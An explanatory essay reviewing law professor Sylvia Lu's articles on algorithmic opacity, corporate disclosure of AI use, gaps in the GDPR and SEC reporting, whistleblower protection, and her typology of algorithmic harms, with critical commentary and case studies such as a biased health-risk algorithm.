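# Sylvia Lu on Legal Accountability for Algorithmic Harms and AI Regulation

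## Sylvia Lu's career and the problem of opaque algorithms

Sylvia Lu is a law professor at American University in Washington, DC, who writes about how the law should treat artificial intelligence (AI) systems that nobody outside the company running them can inspect. Legal scholars usually call this subject algorithmic accountability. They ask who is responsible when a system that ranks, scores or sorts people makes a mistake, and how anyone outside the company would find out. Across three law review articles, Lu argues that AI does small, hard-to-see damage to people's privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, that secrecy lets the damage add up, and that companies should have to disclose more and be held accountable for more.

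According to her curriculum vitae (2026), Lu has been an assistant professor at American University Washington College of Law since August 2025, and was a faculty fellow and visiting assistant professor at the University of Michigan from July 2023 to July 2025. Web pages often still describe her as a scholar at Michigan. The author page at LLRX, an online journal for legal researchers, lists her as a faculty fellow there. So does the author note in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2024), a freely available draft of her main article, which probably helps to keep the outdated description in use. American University says she specializes in privacy, technology and tort law.

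Lu trained in the field at the University of California, Berkeley, where she earned an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) in 2020 and a J.S.D. (the research doctorate) in 2023, with a dissertation comparing approaches to AI regulation. Before that, she worked in the copyright office of Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office, earned a first law degree at master's level, and completed all but the dissertation for a doctorate in business. Her business training shows in her tendency to start from what a company has to put in its reports, rather than from litigation, as many writers on AI and civil rights do.

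Judging by the titles, the first of the three articles grew out of her LL.M. paper. *Algorithmic Opacity, Private Accountability, and Corporate Social Disclosure* (Lu, 2021) argues that American securities law, which already requires listed companies to report to investors, should also require them to report on their algorithms. *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* (Lu, 2022) uses Google as a case study and concludes that even the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, does too little about AI whose workings outsiders cannot see. (The journal's copyright line is dated 2022, though her curriculum vitae lists the article under 2023.) The latest article, *Regulating AI Harms* (Lu, 2026), is the published version of the 2024 draft. It sorts the harms into types and proposes legal duties to match. The published title uses "AI harm" in place of the draft's "algorithmic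 harm", her term for damage that AI applications do to civil rights and democratic values.

Lu's articles share most of the same ideas, but their main focus shifts from opacity to harm. Her 2021 article treats opacity as the problem and disclosure as the remedy. In 2022 she applied much the same remedy to a more specific harm, the loss of data privacy. Her 2024 draft focuses on harm and treats opacity as one of two "aggravating factors", conditions that let a harm go undetected or uncorrected and so grow. The other is what she calls accountability paucity, a lack of mechanisms, inside companies or in law, for holding someone responsible for the harm. The draft still includes disclosure as one of several legal duties.

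### Why outsiders cannot see in

Lu uses "algorithmic opacity" to mean outsiders' inability to inspect how an AI system works and what it does. In the 2022 article, Lu attributes this opacity to the technology, trade secret law and the way companies manage AI out of public view.

Google's search ranking is an old example in this literature. If a business that competes with Google never appears in the unpaid search results, the ranking formula may have rated its pages low, or Google may have intervened manually. Rubel (2016) explains in a review of *The Black Box Society* that the business cannot tell which happened.

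Technical complexity is part of the obstacle. In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules, and a patient reader can trace a result back through the code to the line that produced it. A machine learning system gets its rules from data. Its developers feed it examples, and a procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good enough. In deep learning, those numbers link many layers of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. Lu stresses that the layers change together as the system learns, which makes its structure harder for a person to follow and its future behaviour harder to predict. She adds that most consumers, regulators and shareholders lack the expertise to understand these systems.

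Her account relies rather heavily on the idea that algorithms change. Some systems do keep learning in use, but many neural networks stay the same between releases because the developer fixes their parameters after training. These networks are still hard to interpret, because no single parameter among billions corresponds to a reason. This technical obstacle would remain even if no model changed and Google published everything. Our invisible business could download the entire ranking system and still not learn why it ranks where it does. With enough access, though, it could test the system by changing one thing about a page and seeing whether the ranking moves.

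Trade secret law stands in the way of that access. An inventor who wants a patent has to publish how the invention works. Trade secret protection goes to the holder who publishes nothing, and lasts as long as the secret does. In the EU, Lu notes, copyright and patent law hardly protect algorithms, which leaves trade secrecy as the main route. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016), information has to meet three conditions:

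- it is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Google's ranking formula easily meets these conditions. So does much other information, because the conditions aren't limited to technology. In the directive's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the operative text), EU lawmakers mention information on customers and suppliers, business plans and market research. A company could plausibly include its choice of training data or its internal tests for bias in this category.

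A company can also claim more secrecy than the law would grant. In the 2024 draft, Lu argues that nobody can confirm that software qualifies as a trade secret unless critical parts of it, such as the source code, are disclosed to a court, and that this disclosure endangers its confidentiality. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to claim secrecy broadly. Lu writes that such claims can cover unrepresentative databases, unauthorised collection of sensitive data and feeds built to be addictive, among other things.

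This somewhat overstates the dilemma for courts. A judge can examine code in private or restrict it to the other side's lawyers and experts, and Lu acknowledges in a footnote that a legitimate public interest can override a trade secret. But a judge can do this only in a lawsuit, and someone has to suspect a problem before they sue. When the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge in 2018 that Facebook's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men, its lawyer had trouble even identifying plaintiffs. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," she explained, as quoted in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019). The dilemma over source code matters mainly because so few disputes get far enough for a judge to resolve it.

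There is a respectable case for some secrecy. Google says little about its ranking so that website owners cannot game it, which would make the results worse for searchers. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) take this concern seriously but doubt that it should be decisive. They argue that decision-makers who cite gaming or trade secrecy may also be hiding choices that benefit themselves at society's expense. They would decide whether to require disclosure by looking at the accuracy of a system's proxies (the measurable things it uses to stand in for what it is supposed to judge) and the pattern of its errors. For a search engine, that would mean asking how well its signals track what searchers want, and who loses out when they fail. Lu's treatment is less helpful here, because she shows that companies can overclaim secrecy but not how to identify the claims that deserve respect.

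The remaining obstacle is what Lu calls managerial invisibility, a lack of access to information about a firm's data management measures and the organisation it has built to comply with the law. Even if Google disclosed its formula and explained it clearly, outsiders would still not know whether anyone at the company checks the results for bias, what they found last year, or how much money goes into fixing it. Lu thinks Google is unlikely to volunteer this information because compiling it takes time and money and disclosing it may alarm customers. In the 2024 draft, she adds that companies often know the most about the harms their systems cause or are likely to cause, and that what they report to regulators often never reaches the public.

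In a footnote to the 2022 article, Lu thanks Andrew Selbst, a scholar of law and technology who commented on the paper at that year's Privacy Law Scholars Conference, for suggesting organisational opacity as a new category. It may be the most useful of the three for lawmakers. No statute can make a neural network simple, and narrowing trade secret law would mean a fight with every industry that relies on it. A company's risk controls, however, are already written down in ordinary language or could be, and governments have long experience of ordering companies to report.

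Lu's evidence for how much harm opacity conceals is mostly a series of scandals. They include Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy whose algorithms processed the data of up to 87 million people without authorisation, and the internal problems at Facebook that a whistleblower revealed. In these cases, outsiders found out late, and from insiders. The cases cannot show how much harm never came out, and because they are scandals, they are the worst known examples rather than typical ones. Opacity also does not shield companies completely. Lu counts at least €205 million in data protection fines against Google by May 2022, so European regulators evidently managed to establish some violations from outside. It seems safer to say that opacity makes enforcement slow and patchy than that it prevents it.

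### What Lu took from Pasquale, Burrell and Katyal

Much of the groundwork for Lu's work was laid before she started. The phrase "black box" became common in legal writing in good part because of Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about secret algorithms in finance, online search and the scoring of people's reputations. Rubel explains that Pasquale uses the phrase in two senses: the recorder in an aircraft, which monitors everything, and a device whose workings are a mystery. Both apply in a black box society, where companies watch people closely and people cannot tell what the companies do with the information. Pasquale also distinguished actual secrecy, legal secrecy and deliberate obfuscation, and criticized Google's hidden ranking.

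Rubel's review also raises an objection that applies to Lu. He points out that obscurity in search matters largely because Google dominates the market, while obscurity in hiring matters because workers have little bargaining power. Since the obscurity has different causes and does different damage in each case, he questions whether it should be treated as one phenomenon. He also asks what transparency is for. If it is a matter of respect, people should get an explanation whether or not it benefits them, but if explanations are only a means to better outcomes, closer regulation might work better.

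Lu's first two articles are open to this objection because opacity is their common theme. Her later focus on harm gives her an answer, though she does not present it as a reply to Rubel. In her 2024 account, every kind of opacity matters because it stops people from detecting and correcting harms. This mostly commits her to the view that transparency is a means, and she still needs evidence that disclosure leads companies to do less harm.

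Lu cites recent research on opacity for her three-part division and points to Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine "Thinks"*. Burrell distinguished deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the technical illiteracy of most of the public, and the opacity that comes from how machine learning works at scale. Lu combines the last two into one technical category. Her legal category is close to Burrell's deliberate secrecy, but it emphasizes the law that permits the secrecy rather than the company that keeps the secret. Burrell has no separate category for managerial invisibility.

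Lu draws most on the work of Sonia Katyal, the Berkeley professor who supervised her LL.M. paper. Katyal argued that trade secret law and civil rights law had developed separately, which let private companies take over public functions without the openness people expect of government. Companies could withhold information even from paying customers. When the New York Police Department decided to replace software from the data company Palantir with IBM's, Palantir refused to hand over a readable version of its analysis of the police's own records.

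Katyal proposed that industry regulate itself, with professional bodies writing codes of conduct and companies preparing "human impact statements". In these statements, modelled partly on environmental law, companies would identify the groups a system might affect, study how its errors affect each group, and consider less discriminatory designs. The people responsible for compliance would be separate from those who wrote the algorithm. Because a company may be too lenient when assessing itself, Katyal also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers such as Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements when he exposed Cambridge Analytica. She wrote that government intervention would be "much more effective" than self-regulation, but she saw almost no interest in it from the American government of the day.

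Lu kept nearly all of this. She cites Katyal for the argument about source code and the courts, and her own proposals include impact assessments and whistleblower protection. Her term "accountability paucity" also echoes Katyal's headings on the "paucity" of anti-discrimination and privacy law. Lu differs from Katyal on who should act. Katyal expected little from the state and looked to industry and conscientious employees, whereas Lu wants the law to compel companies to report. Since her first article, she has looked for a way to do this in the rules on what companies must tell their investors.

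## Duties to disclose how companies use AI

### Reporting to investors

Each year, American companies whose shares trade on an exchange file a report on Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the securities markets. Rules called Regulation S-K determine what the narrative parts must cover, including the business, its main risks and its pending lawsuits. In her 2021 article, Lu proposed using this system for disclosures about algorithms. One advantage is that companies file the reports whether or not anyone has complained. Another is that investors can sue over misleading statements in them.

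Lu blames algorithmic opacity on a "regulatory void" in these rules. Regulation S-K has no item on algorithms, so a company mentions them only where they bear on something it has to report anyway. She wants reports to cover the technical traits of a company's algorithms, the dangers they pose and how the company governs them. She thinks shareholders need this too, because a hidden problem can ruin a business without warning. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy about two months after its scandal broke. (Facebook, whose users' data it had processed, carried on.)

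Four principles would govern the reports. Stakeholder consideration means writing for the consumers, employees and others whom a system affects, as well as for shareholders. Sustainability consideration means including a company's longer-term effects on society. Comprehensible disclosure means explaining systems so that people without technical training can understand them. Minimum necessary disclosure means limiting the reports to matters of public concern, which protects core secrets and spares readers irrelevant detail. In the 2022 article, Lu notes that American investors sometimes receive so much irrelevant material that it confuses them.

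The SEC's disclosure rules are based on what is material to investors, which makes them hard to use for informing other stakeholders. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Many harms don't meet that test. The €205 million in European fines that Lu counts against Google came to less than a tenth of one percent of its parent company's revenue for 2021 alone. If an advertising system hid job notices from women, and the company expected a penalty of that size, it could reasonably conclude that shareholders did not need to know. Lu's proposal would therefore require changing whom the reports are for, which is a much bigger reform than adding a topic to them.

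Companies have started to write about AI anyway. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examines more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and finds that the share that mention AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. Many of the passages are generic or omit what the company is doing about the risk. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues looked at more than 7,800 filings about AI on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events, and found about two-thirds overwhelmingly positive.

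This is roughly what one would expect from a general duty to report risks. A vague warning is easy to write and offers some protection if investors sue, so companies have little reason to go further. Strauss and colleagues propose a specific annual disclosure item on AI and a duty to report AI incidents, drawing on the SEC's rules for cybersecurity. Their evidence supports Lu's view that companies will disclose little useful information until a rule requires specific details.

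OnLabor's *What SEC AI Disclosure Rules Have to Do with Union Bargaining* describes a recommendation by the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee that listed companies report how AI affects consumers and their internal operations. But the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, considers the existing rules sufficient, according to Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance*. In January 2026 he opened a review of Regulation S-K. Gunderson Dettmer's *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* quotes him as wanting "the minimum effective dose of regulation" that will elicit what is material to investors.

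That closely resembles Lu's minimum necessary principle. But Atkins would leave everything beyond investors' needs to market forces, and Lu starts from the belief that they have failed. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, challenged the worry about overload that Atkins and Lu share in its comments to the SEC.

### Where the GDPR falls short

The proposal seems better suited to Europe, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Lu chooses the GDPR in the 2022 article for a similar reason. It is among the strictest privacy laws in the world, so if opacity makes it ineffective, weaker laws are unlikely to work better.

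The GDPR lets a company process personal data only on a legal ground, such as consent, which has to be specific and informed. Companies provide the information in privacy notices. In a European Commission survey that Lu cites, around 60% of Europeans said they read these notices, but only 13% read them in full. Lu argues that even people who read the full notice do not learn much. Companies do not have to explain in it how they use AI on the data or what risks this creates, and readers cannot check whether a company does what it promises in the notice.

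Lu uses Google as her test case. Its Privacy Checkup led users through separate settings for advertising, web and app activity, location history, YouTube history and more, each with a lengthy description. In its privacy policy, Google said it used data to provide "better services" to all users, which covers almost anything. Google described its automated systems in a few favourable sentences, saying that they personalise results and recognise patterns, and mentioned no risks. At the time, it faced an American lawsuit over tracking people in its browser's "incognito" mode and a European investigation into its handling of location data.

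Lu also looked for evidence of data protection by design, the GDPR's requirement that companies build privacy into their technology from the start. She found one specific measure, federated learning, which trains a model on users' devices so their data can stay there. She argues that because the standard is vague, a company can adopt nearly any privacy technique and say it has complied.

Her reading of the documents shows convincingly that Google's users could not have known what they were agreeing to, but it is weaker evidence of a gap in the law. The GDPR already requires companies to specify their purposes and inform users clearly, and in 2019 the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million over inadequate information and invalid consent for personalised advertising. The notices Lu read were published after that fine and were still vague. Poor enforcement explains this vagueness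 at least as well as missing rules do, and it could undermine a new disclosure duty too. In *Why the GDPR May Fail to Protect Individuals from Privacy Risks* (2022), a post for a Duke University blog, Lu does say that she found both loopholes in the text and gaps between the law as written and the law in practice.

Her strongest evidence of loopholes concerns Article 22, on automated decisions. Lu finds three limits in it:

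- The system has to make a decision about a person, so a tool that only produces information for someone else may escape.
- The decision has to have legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a job opportunity counts, but the regulators' guidance leaves out most online advertising and personalised content.
- The decision has to rest solely on automated processing, so a company can avoid the rule by claiming that its staff take part.

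There are also exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to. Someone desperate for a loan will probably consent. Opacity makes these problems worse, because outsiders cannot see whether an employee considers each case or just clicks "approve". Lu suggests that Google could say its search ranking involves some human intervention and has no legal effect on anyone.

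The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since closed part of this gap. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that the applicant would repay. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, stress that this applies only if lenders rely heavily on the score. SCHUFA had argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. Had the Court agreed, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

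The ruling also settled a question Lu had left open, whether people must object before Article 22 protects them. They need not, because the article is a prohibition in principle. But Article 22 still covers only decisions with significant effects, so it probably still excludes Google's ranking. Heavy reliance also depends on how a lender's staff behave, and outsiders lack that kind of organisational information.

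The CJEU considered trade secrets directly in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment had found her insufficiently creditworthy, and she asked for the logic behind it. The CJEU held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, but it does not have to hand over the algorithm, and a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation anyway. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

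A company that claims trade secrecy must now show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs both sides' interests. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ Judgement on Credit Scoring* discusses an Austrian provision that generally denied access if it would endanger a business secret. The Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with EU law.

Together, the rulings make the GDPR considerably stronger than it was when Lu criticised it in 2022. But each explanation must still be requested individually, by someone who already knows that a system scored them. Even many such explanations would not reveal that the system refuses one group more often than another. Lu proposes regular public reports to address that problem.

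### What a company would report

Lu's model was the Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD), an EU law that required large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to report on environmental, social and human rights matters. Lu places data protection under human rights. The NFRD also avoids the difficulty with American securities law, because information can be material under it if it concerns a company's effects on other people as well as its own finances. She would treat large companies' use of AI as material by default. That was a bolder default in 2022 than it is now. Large companies now use AI almost everywhere, so someone still has to decide which systems are important enough to report.

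To protect trade secrets, she proposes two layers of disclosure, as she did in the 2021 article. Large companies that develop AI products or services would regularly publish a limited, readable account. Complete disclosure, including source code or databases, would go only to a competent authority that needed it for an investigation and had to keep it confidential. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests that this is workable, since it sets out a similar arrangement in which the customer receives an explanation and the court receives the trade secrets.

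Companies could still object that the public layer contains trade secrets, because the legal definition is broad. Lu replies that much of the information she wants disclosed may not qualify as a trade secret, and that the Trade Secrets Directive's exception for legitimate interests may cover privacy. For close cases, Cofone and Strandburg propose a rule based on their test of error patterns. Lopsided errors or strong disparities between social groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut.

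The NFRD had five reporting topics, and Lu adapts each to AI. The table gives an invented example of what a large European bank might publish about a system it has built to decide applications for small loans.

| Topic | What Lu asks for | What the bank might report |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | Where the company uses AI, what data and variables it relies on and why, and expected harm to users | The system decides loans under €10,000 using income, account history and postcode. It may wrongly refuse people with short credit histories. |
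| Policies and due diligence | Who is responsible, what resources they have and how staff supervise automated decisions | A board committee reviews the system twice a year. Six employees re-examine refusals when customers appeal. |
| Outcomes | Whether the policies worked, including legal proceedings | The regulator upheld one complaint about unclear explanations, and the bank rewrote its letters. |
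| Principal risks | What could go wrong, for whom, and what the company is doing about it | Postcode may stand in for ethnicity. The bank is testing a version without it. |
| Key performance indicators | Figures that readers can compare across companies | The system makes 85% of loan decisions. The bank has completed 7 of 10 required data protection impact assessments. |

A journalist could learn a lot from that page, and nothing on it would help a rival copy the system. A civil rights group could use the postcode entry alone to work out where to look for discrimination.

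The performance indicators are the weakest part of Lu's disclosure scheme. She lists eleven, including the share of revenue that comes from AI, the proportion of privacy staff involved in AI operations, the number of internal reports of possible violations and the time taken to respond to incidents. None of them measures how often a system is wrong or whether its errors fall more heavily on some groups. Lu also wants companies to explain whether their systems make biased or erroneous decisions, but without a required figure, a company can answer with general reassurances. Some indicators are also hard to interpret, since a rise in internal reports could mean worse conduct or employees who are more confident about reporting it. The scheme covers data well but testing rather poorly. Yoo (2024), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI*, argues that meaningful transparency has to go beyond an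 algorithm's variables and weights to its training data, testing and later behaviour.

Lu answers the objection that disclosure is expensive by arguing that opacity is expensive too. By May 2022, European regulators had imposed at least 1,079 GDPR fines totaling €1.62 billion, and companies in trouble over privacy also lose customers' trust. But the fines average about €1.5 million each, which would not deter a large bank. If opacity cost companies more than disclosure, many of them would be disclosing already. In the Duke University post, Lu concedes that her proposal means high costs and "radical reforms in business structures". The case for requiring disclosure has to rest on the harm to other people, and she has a good argument there even if disclosure doesn't save companies money.

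Lu responds to concerns about innovation by arguing that people who trust companies will share more data with them. She cites the Norwegian data protection authority, which reported that public distrust was already making developers restrict their use of AI. She adds that innovators could build on the technical and commercial information in the reports. This is in slight tension with her assurance that the reports would not reveal valuable secrets.

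Lu cites research indicating that companies are more likely to comply when they are being watched, but she acknowledges that disclosure cannot fix everything. Companies can respond with boilerplate, as they have in SEC filings. She also describes a more modest effect that seems easier to believe, which is that a company required to explain its systems first has to understand them. For example, to fill in the table, someone at the bank would have to count the missing impact assessments and find out why postcode was in the model.

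The EU has since replaced the NFRD with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which would have extended reporting to roughly 50,000 companies, and then cut the new directive back before most of them had to comply. Under a deal lawmakers reached in December 2025, it applies to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. This narrower scope is still largely compatible with Lu's plan, since she only wanted to cover large developers. But legislators who are removing reporting requirements will not be eager to add eleven indicators on AI.

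Company size is a doubtful criterion for deciding who must report. A hiring software company with 200 employees can screen millions of applicants. Cambridge Analytica, one of Lu's main examples, was a small private consultancy that would not have had to file a report.

Voluntary disclosure standards are emerging. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft the non-profit released for testing in July, is meant to help companies identify material information on AI's impacts, risks and opportunities for their financial and other public reports. Its content closely resembles Lu's remedy, but in 2022 she called for a binding duty with annual, audited reports, arguing that flexible standards let companies leave out inaccurate, biased or manipulative practices.

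### Employees as a check on the reports

An auditor can catch some false statements, but much of what matters in these reports is known only to the people who run the systems. Like Katyal before her, Lu therefore pairs disclosure with protection for employees and other insiders who report wrongdoing. Her model is the EU's Whistleblower Directive (2019), which lets an employee report inside the company or directly to an authority. If neither responds in time, or if the public is in imminent danger, she can go to the press. The employer may not dismiss or demote her for reporting, even if she reveals trade secrets, as long as she had reasonable grounds to believe her report was true.

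The reporting duty and the whistleblower protection depend on each other more than Lu makes explicit. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, but much harmful conduct is lawful. Suppose an engineer at the bank knows the postcode variable is hurting minority applicants, and the annual report denies it. If disclosure is voluntary, she may have trouble naming a law the bank has broken, whereas under a reporting duty the false report is itself a breach.

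Lu's main example is Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who in 2021 released tens of thousands of internal documents on the harmful effects of the company's services. Haugen worked in the United States, where the directive did not apply. She complained to the SEC, alleging that Facebook had misled its investors. Securities law was therefore of some use against a secretive technology company, much as Lu had hoped, but the information came from an employee's complaint rather than an annual report.

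Lawmakers have since added whistleblower protections to AI laws. From August 2, 2026, the EU AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models. These employees can report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", which the statute defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

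The European protection is close to what Lu asked for, but the Californian one targets a different kind of harm. Most of the damage she writes about, such as a leaked location history or an unfair refusal, is far too small to qualify, and most of the companies that cause it do not train frontier models. If the bank were in California, its engineer would have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report suspected violations of law, and would again need to identify a law that the bank had broken.

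## What counts as an algorithmic harm

In her main article, *Regulating AI Harms*, Lu argues that the law should recognise even harms too small to concern investors or be covered by a law about catastrophes, and she proposes a typology of them. She circulated the draft in September 2024, and the *Florida Law Review* published the article on January 1, 2026 (volume 78, page 323). The revised abstract keeps the typology, which the draft sets out in detail.

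Lu defines a harm as something that leaves a person's interest in a worse condition than it would otherwise have been in. Applying this definition requires a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, but Lu makes that comparison for few of her examples.

### Why small harms can matter

Lu identifies three attributes of algorithmic harms: ubiquity, intangibility and aggregation. The harms are ubiquitous because AI is hard to avoid. She cites an estimate that more than 70% of Americans deal with it in daily life, sometimes through systems that someone else chose, such as a lender's credit model. The harms are intangible because they often cause no financial loss or injury at the time. A shopper feels nothing when a camera scans their face, and may never notice anything unless a thief later misuses the data.

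Lu's argument depends mostly on aggregation, a word she uses for several different processes. One is repetition, as when a feed holds a teenager's attention for a few extra minutes every day. Another is combination, as when dozens of apps each collect something trivial and a data broker merges it all into a profile. A third is scale, as when a large platform does slight damage to each of a billion users. Lu treats these much alike, but they need different evidence. Combining data can clearly create a new harm, since someone's purchases and movements together may reveal a pregnancy that neither reveals alone. Repeating a nudge a hundred times might change a person's mind, or the person might learn to ignore it.

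Lu counts many people besides dissatisfied customers among those harmed. Face recognition in a street captures everyone who walks past, and a person who posts about her family exposes them too. Algorithms also sort strangers into groups by their behaviour. Lu gives the example of a data broker that put Facebook users into categories such as "AIDS patients". Those people did not know they belonged to a group, so they could hardly organise or sue together. People who share a race or an income level may at least suspect that a system treats them worse, though Lu notes that they often have less money to fight it.

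The harm to society is more indirect. Under the U.S. Constitution, the police generally need a warrant for a search that intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu worries that constant tracking will teach people to expect less privacy, and that the law will then protect less of it. If she is right, even people no company has tracked would lose some protection.

### The four primary harms

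Lu describes the erosion of privacy as extracting data and then inferring more from it. Clearview AI scraped billions of photographs from the internet to build a tool that identifies people by their faces. Leaks of such data are especially serious because people cannot replace their faces as they would a password. A company might also infer someone's mental health from the wording of their posts. Lu argues that privacy law often does not cover such inferences because it governs data that companies collect from people, not sensitive information that a model generates.

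Undermining autonomy means interfering with people's choices by deceiving them, pressuring them, or using a profile to find their weak points. Lu borrows the legal scholar Karen Yeung's term "hypernudge" for a system that keeps rearranging what a person sees in order to steer her, without forbidding any option or changing its cost. One of Lu's examples is YouTube's practice of playing advertisements until users agree to subscribe, but this is a poor example of an intangible harm because those users know what is happening to them. Cambridge Analytica fits better, because voters did not know that the consultancy had profiled them. Lu writes that its advertisements led to consequential manipulation of voters in the 2016 presidential election, but nobody has shown how many votes they changed, if any.

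Diminishing equality covers systems that work worse for some people, spread prejudice or make unfair decisions. An automated photo checker rejected an Asian man's passport picture because it wrongly registered his eyes as closed. Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced racist and sexist messages within a day of its public release in 2016. Some hiring software has filtered out women after learning from data that favoured men. Lu points out that high overall accuracy can hide such failures. For example, a face recognition system could identify 85% of its users correctly and still fail on every Black user.

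Lu's category of impaired safety covers harm to physical health, mental health and security. One of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, chatbots have encouraged people to hurt themselves, and criminals can use machine learning to find weak points in a network. Lu also includes social media feeds that encourage excessive use. Her theory of hidden, cumulative damage fits these feeds much better than the Uber crash, because a death is a large, visible harm and courts have long handled road deaths.

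Lu uses cancer prediction to show how one system can cause all four harms. Suppose a patient uses an AI tool that estimates her risk of cancer, perhaps inaccurately, and the company behind it shares the estimate with other companies. This erodes her privacy. One of them uses the estimate in an automated decision to deny her insurance, which diminishes equality. Another undermines her autonomy by using it to push supplements on her when she is anxious. If she then relies on the supplements or on an unproven preventive treatment, her safety suffers too.

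In this hypothetical example, the other harms would not occur if the company could not pass on the estimate, so a strong privacy rule might do more for this patient than separate rules on equality, autonomy and safety. American health privacy law restricts what hospitals and insurers may do with patients' data, but it generally does not cover consumer apps.

Lu's two aggravating factors explain why nobody stops this chain of events. Algorithmic opacity hides the harm from the patient, who does not know that the estimate left the app or that it led to the refusal. Accountability paucity lets the harm go uncorrected, because different groups within a company supply the data, train the model and design the business, and often no manager has to answer for the whole. Victims also lack a law that fits their situation. The two factors reinforce each other, since a company has little reason to look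 for harm that outsiders cannot see and that no law requires it to repair.

Lu does not claim that her list is complete. She leaves out copyright infringement, unfair competition and job losses because they affect people in particular roles, whereas everyone has an interest in privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. She also excludes environmental damage and what she considers highly speculative harms from artificial general intelligence, AI that would surpass human cognitive abilities. Her distinction based on roles is hard to maintain. Biased hiring software affects only job applicants, yet it is among her examples, and losing a job to automation surely matters more to most people than an intrusive advertisement.

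### Other ways of sorting the harms

Rebecca Slaughter, Janice Kopec and Mohamad Batal published an earlier legal typology, *Algorithms and Economic Justice* (2021), when Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency. According to Lu, it distinguishes the discriminatory results of flawed designs from the systemic problems that even sophisticated algorithms produce, including surveillance and unfair competition. Lu objects that these categories depend on technical flaws. She sorts harms by the legal interest at stake, so that her categories still apply when the technology or the cause is new.

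Lu's list would probably be more useful to a legislator deciding what a statute should protect. But an investigator needs to know what went wrong, and she cannot tell from "diminishing equality" whether to look at the data, the goal developers set or the testing.

Lu draws more heavily on Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove's *Privacy Harms* (2022), for both her definition of harm and her account of aggregation. They argued that privacy violations often do minor damage to each of many people and that the damage adds up. Lu considers algorithmic harm a broader category because it extends to equality, safety and more, but Citron and Solove's list of privacy harms already included physical, psychological, autonomy, discrimination, economic, reputational and relationship harms. Lu mainly adds harms that require no misuse of personal data, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, and an explanation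 of why harms go uncorrected.

### What went wrong in the health algorithm

One of Lu's leading examples is supported by unusually good evidence. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Its data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for its extra-help program.

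At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score (4.8 versus 3.8). Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

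The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost, without using race, and the health system treated cost as a stand-in for need. The cost predictions were accurate for both Black and White patients. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they faced more barriers to care and received less of it. The software therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

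Lu blames the scores partly on unrepresentative data, which seems to be a mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Adding more Black patients to the data would probably have improved the cost forecasts without removing the bias. Lu also writes that the software denied Black patients medical treatment, but they missed a program of additional support.

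In other respects, the case strongly supports Lu. No patient could have spotted the problem from their own score, and the researchers found it only because they had rare access to the software's inputs, outputs and goal. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. Doctors corrected little of the bias, although the hospital asked them to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

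### Whether small influences add up

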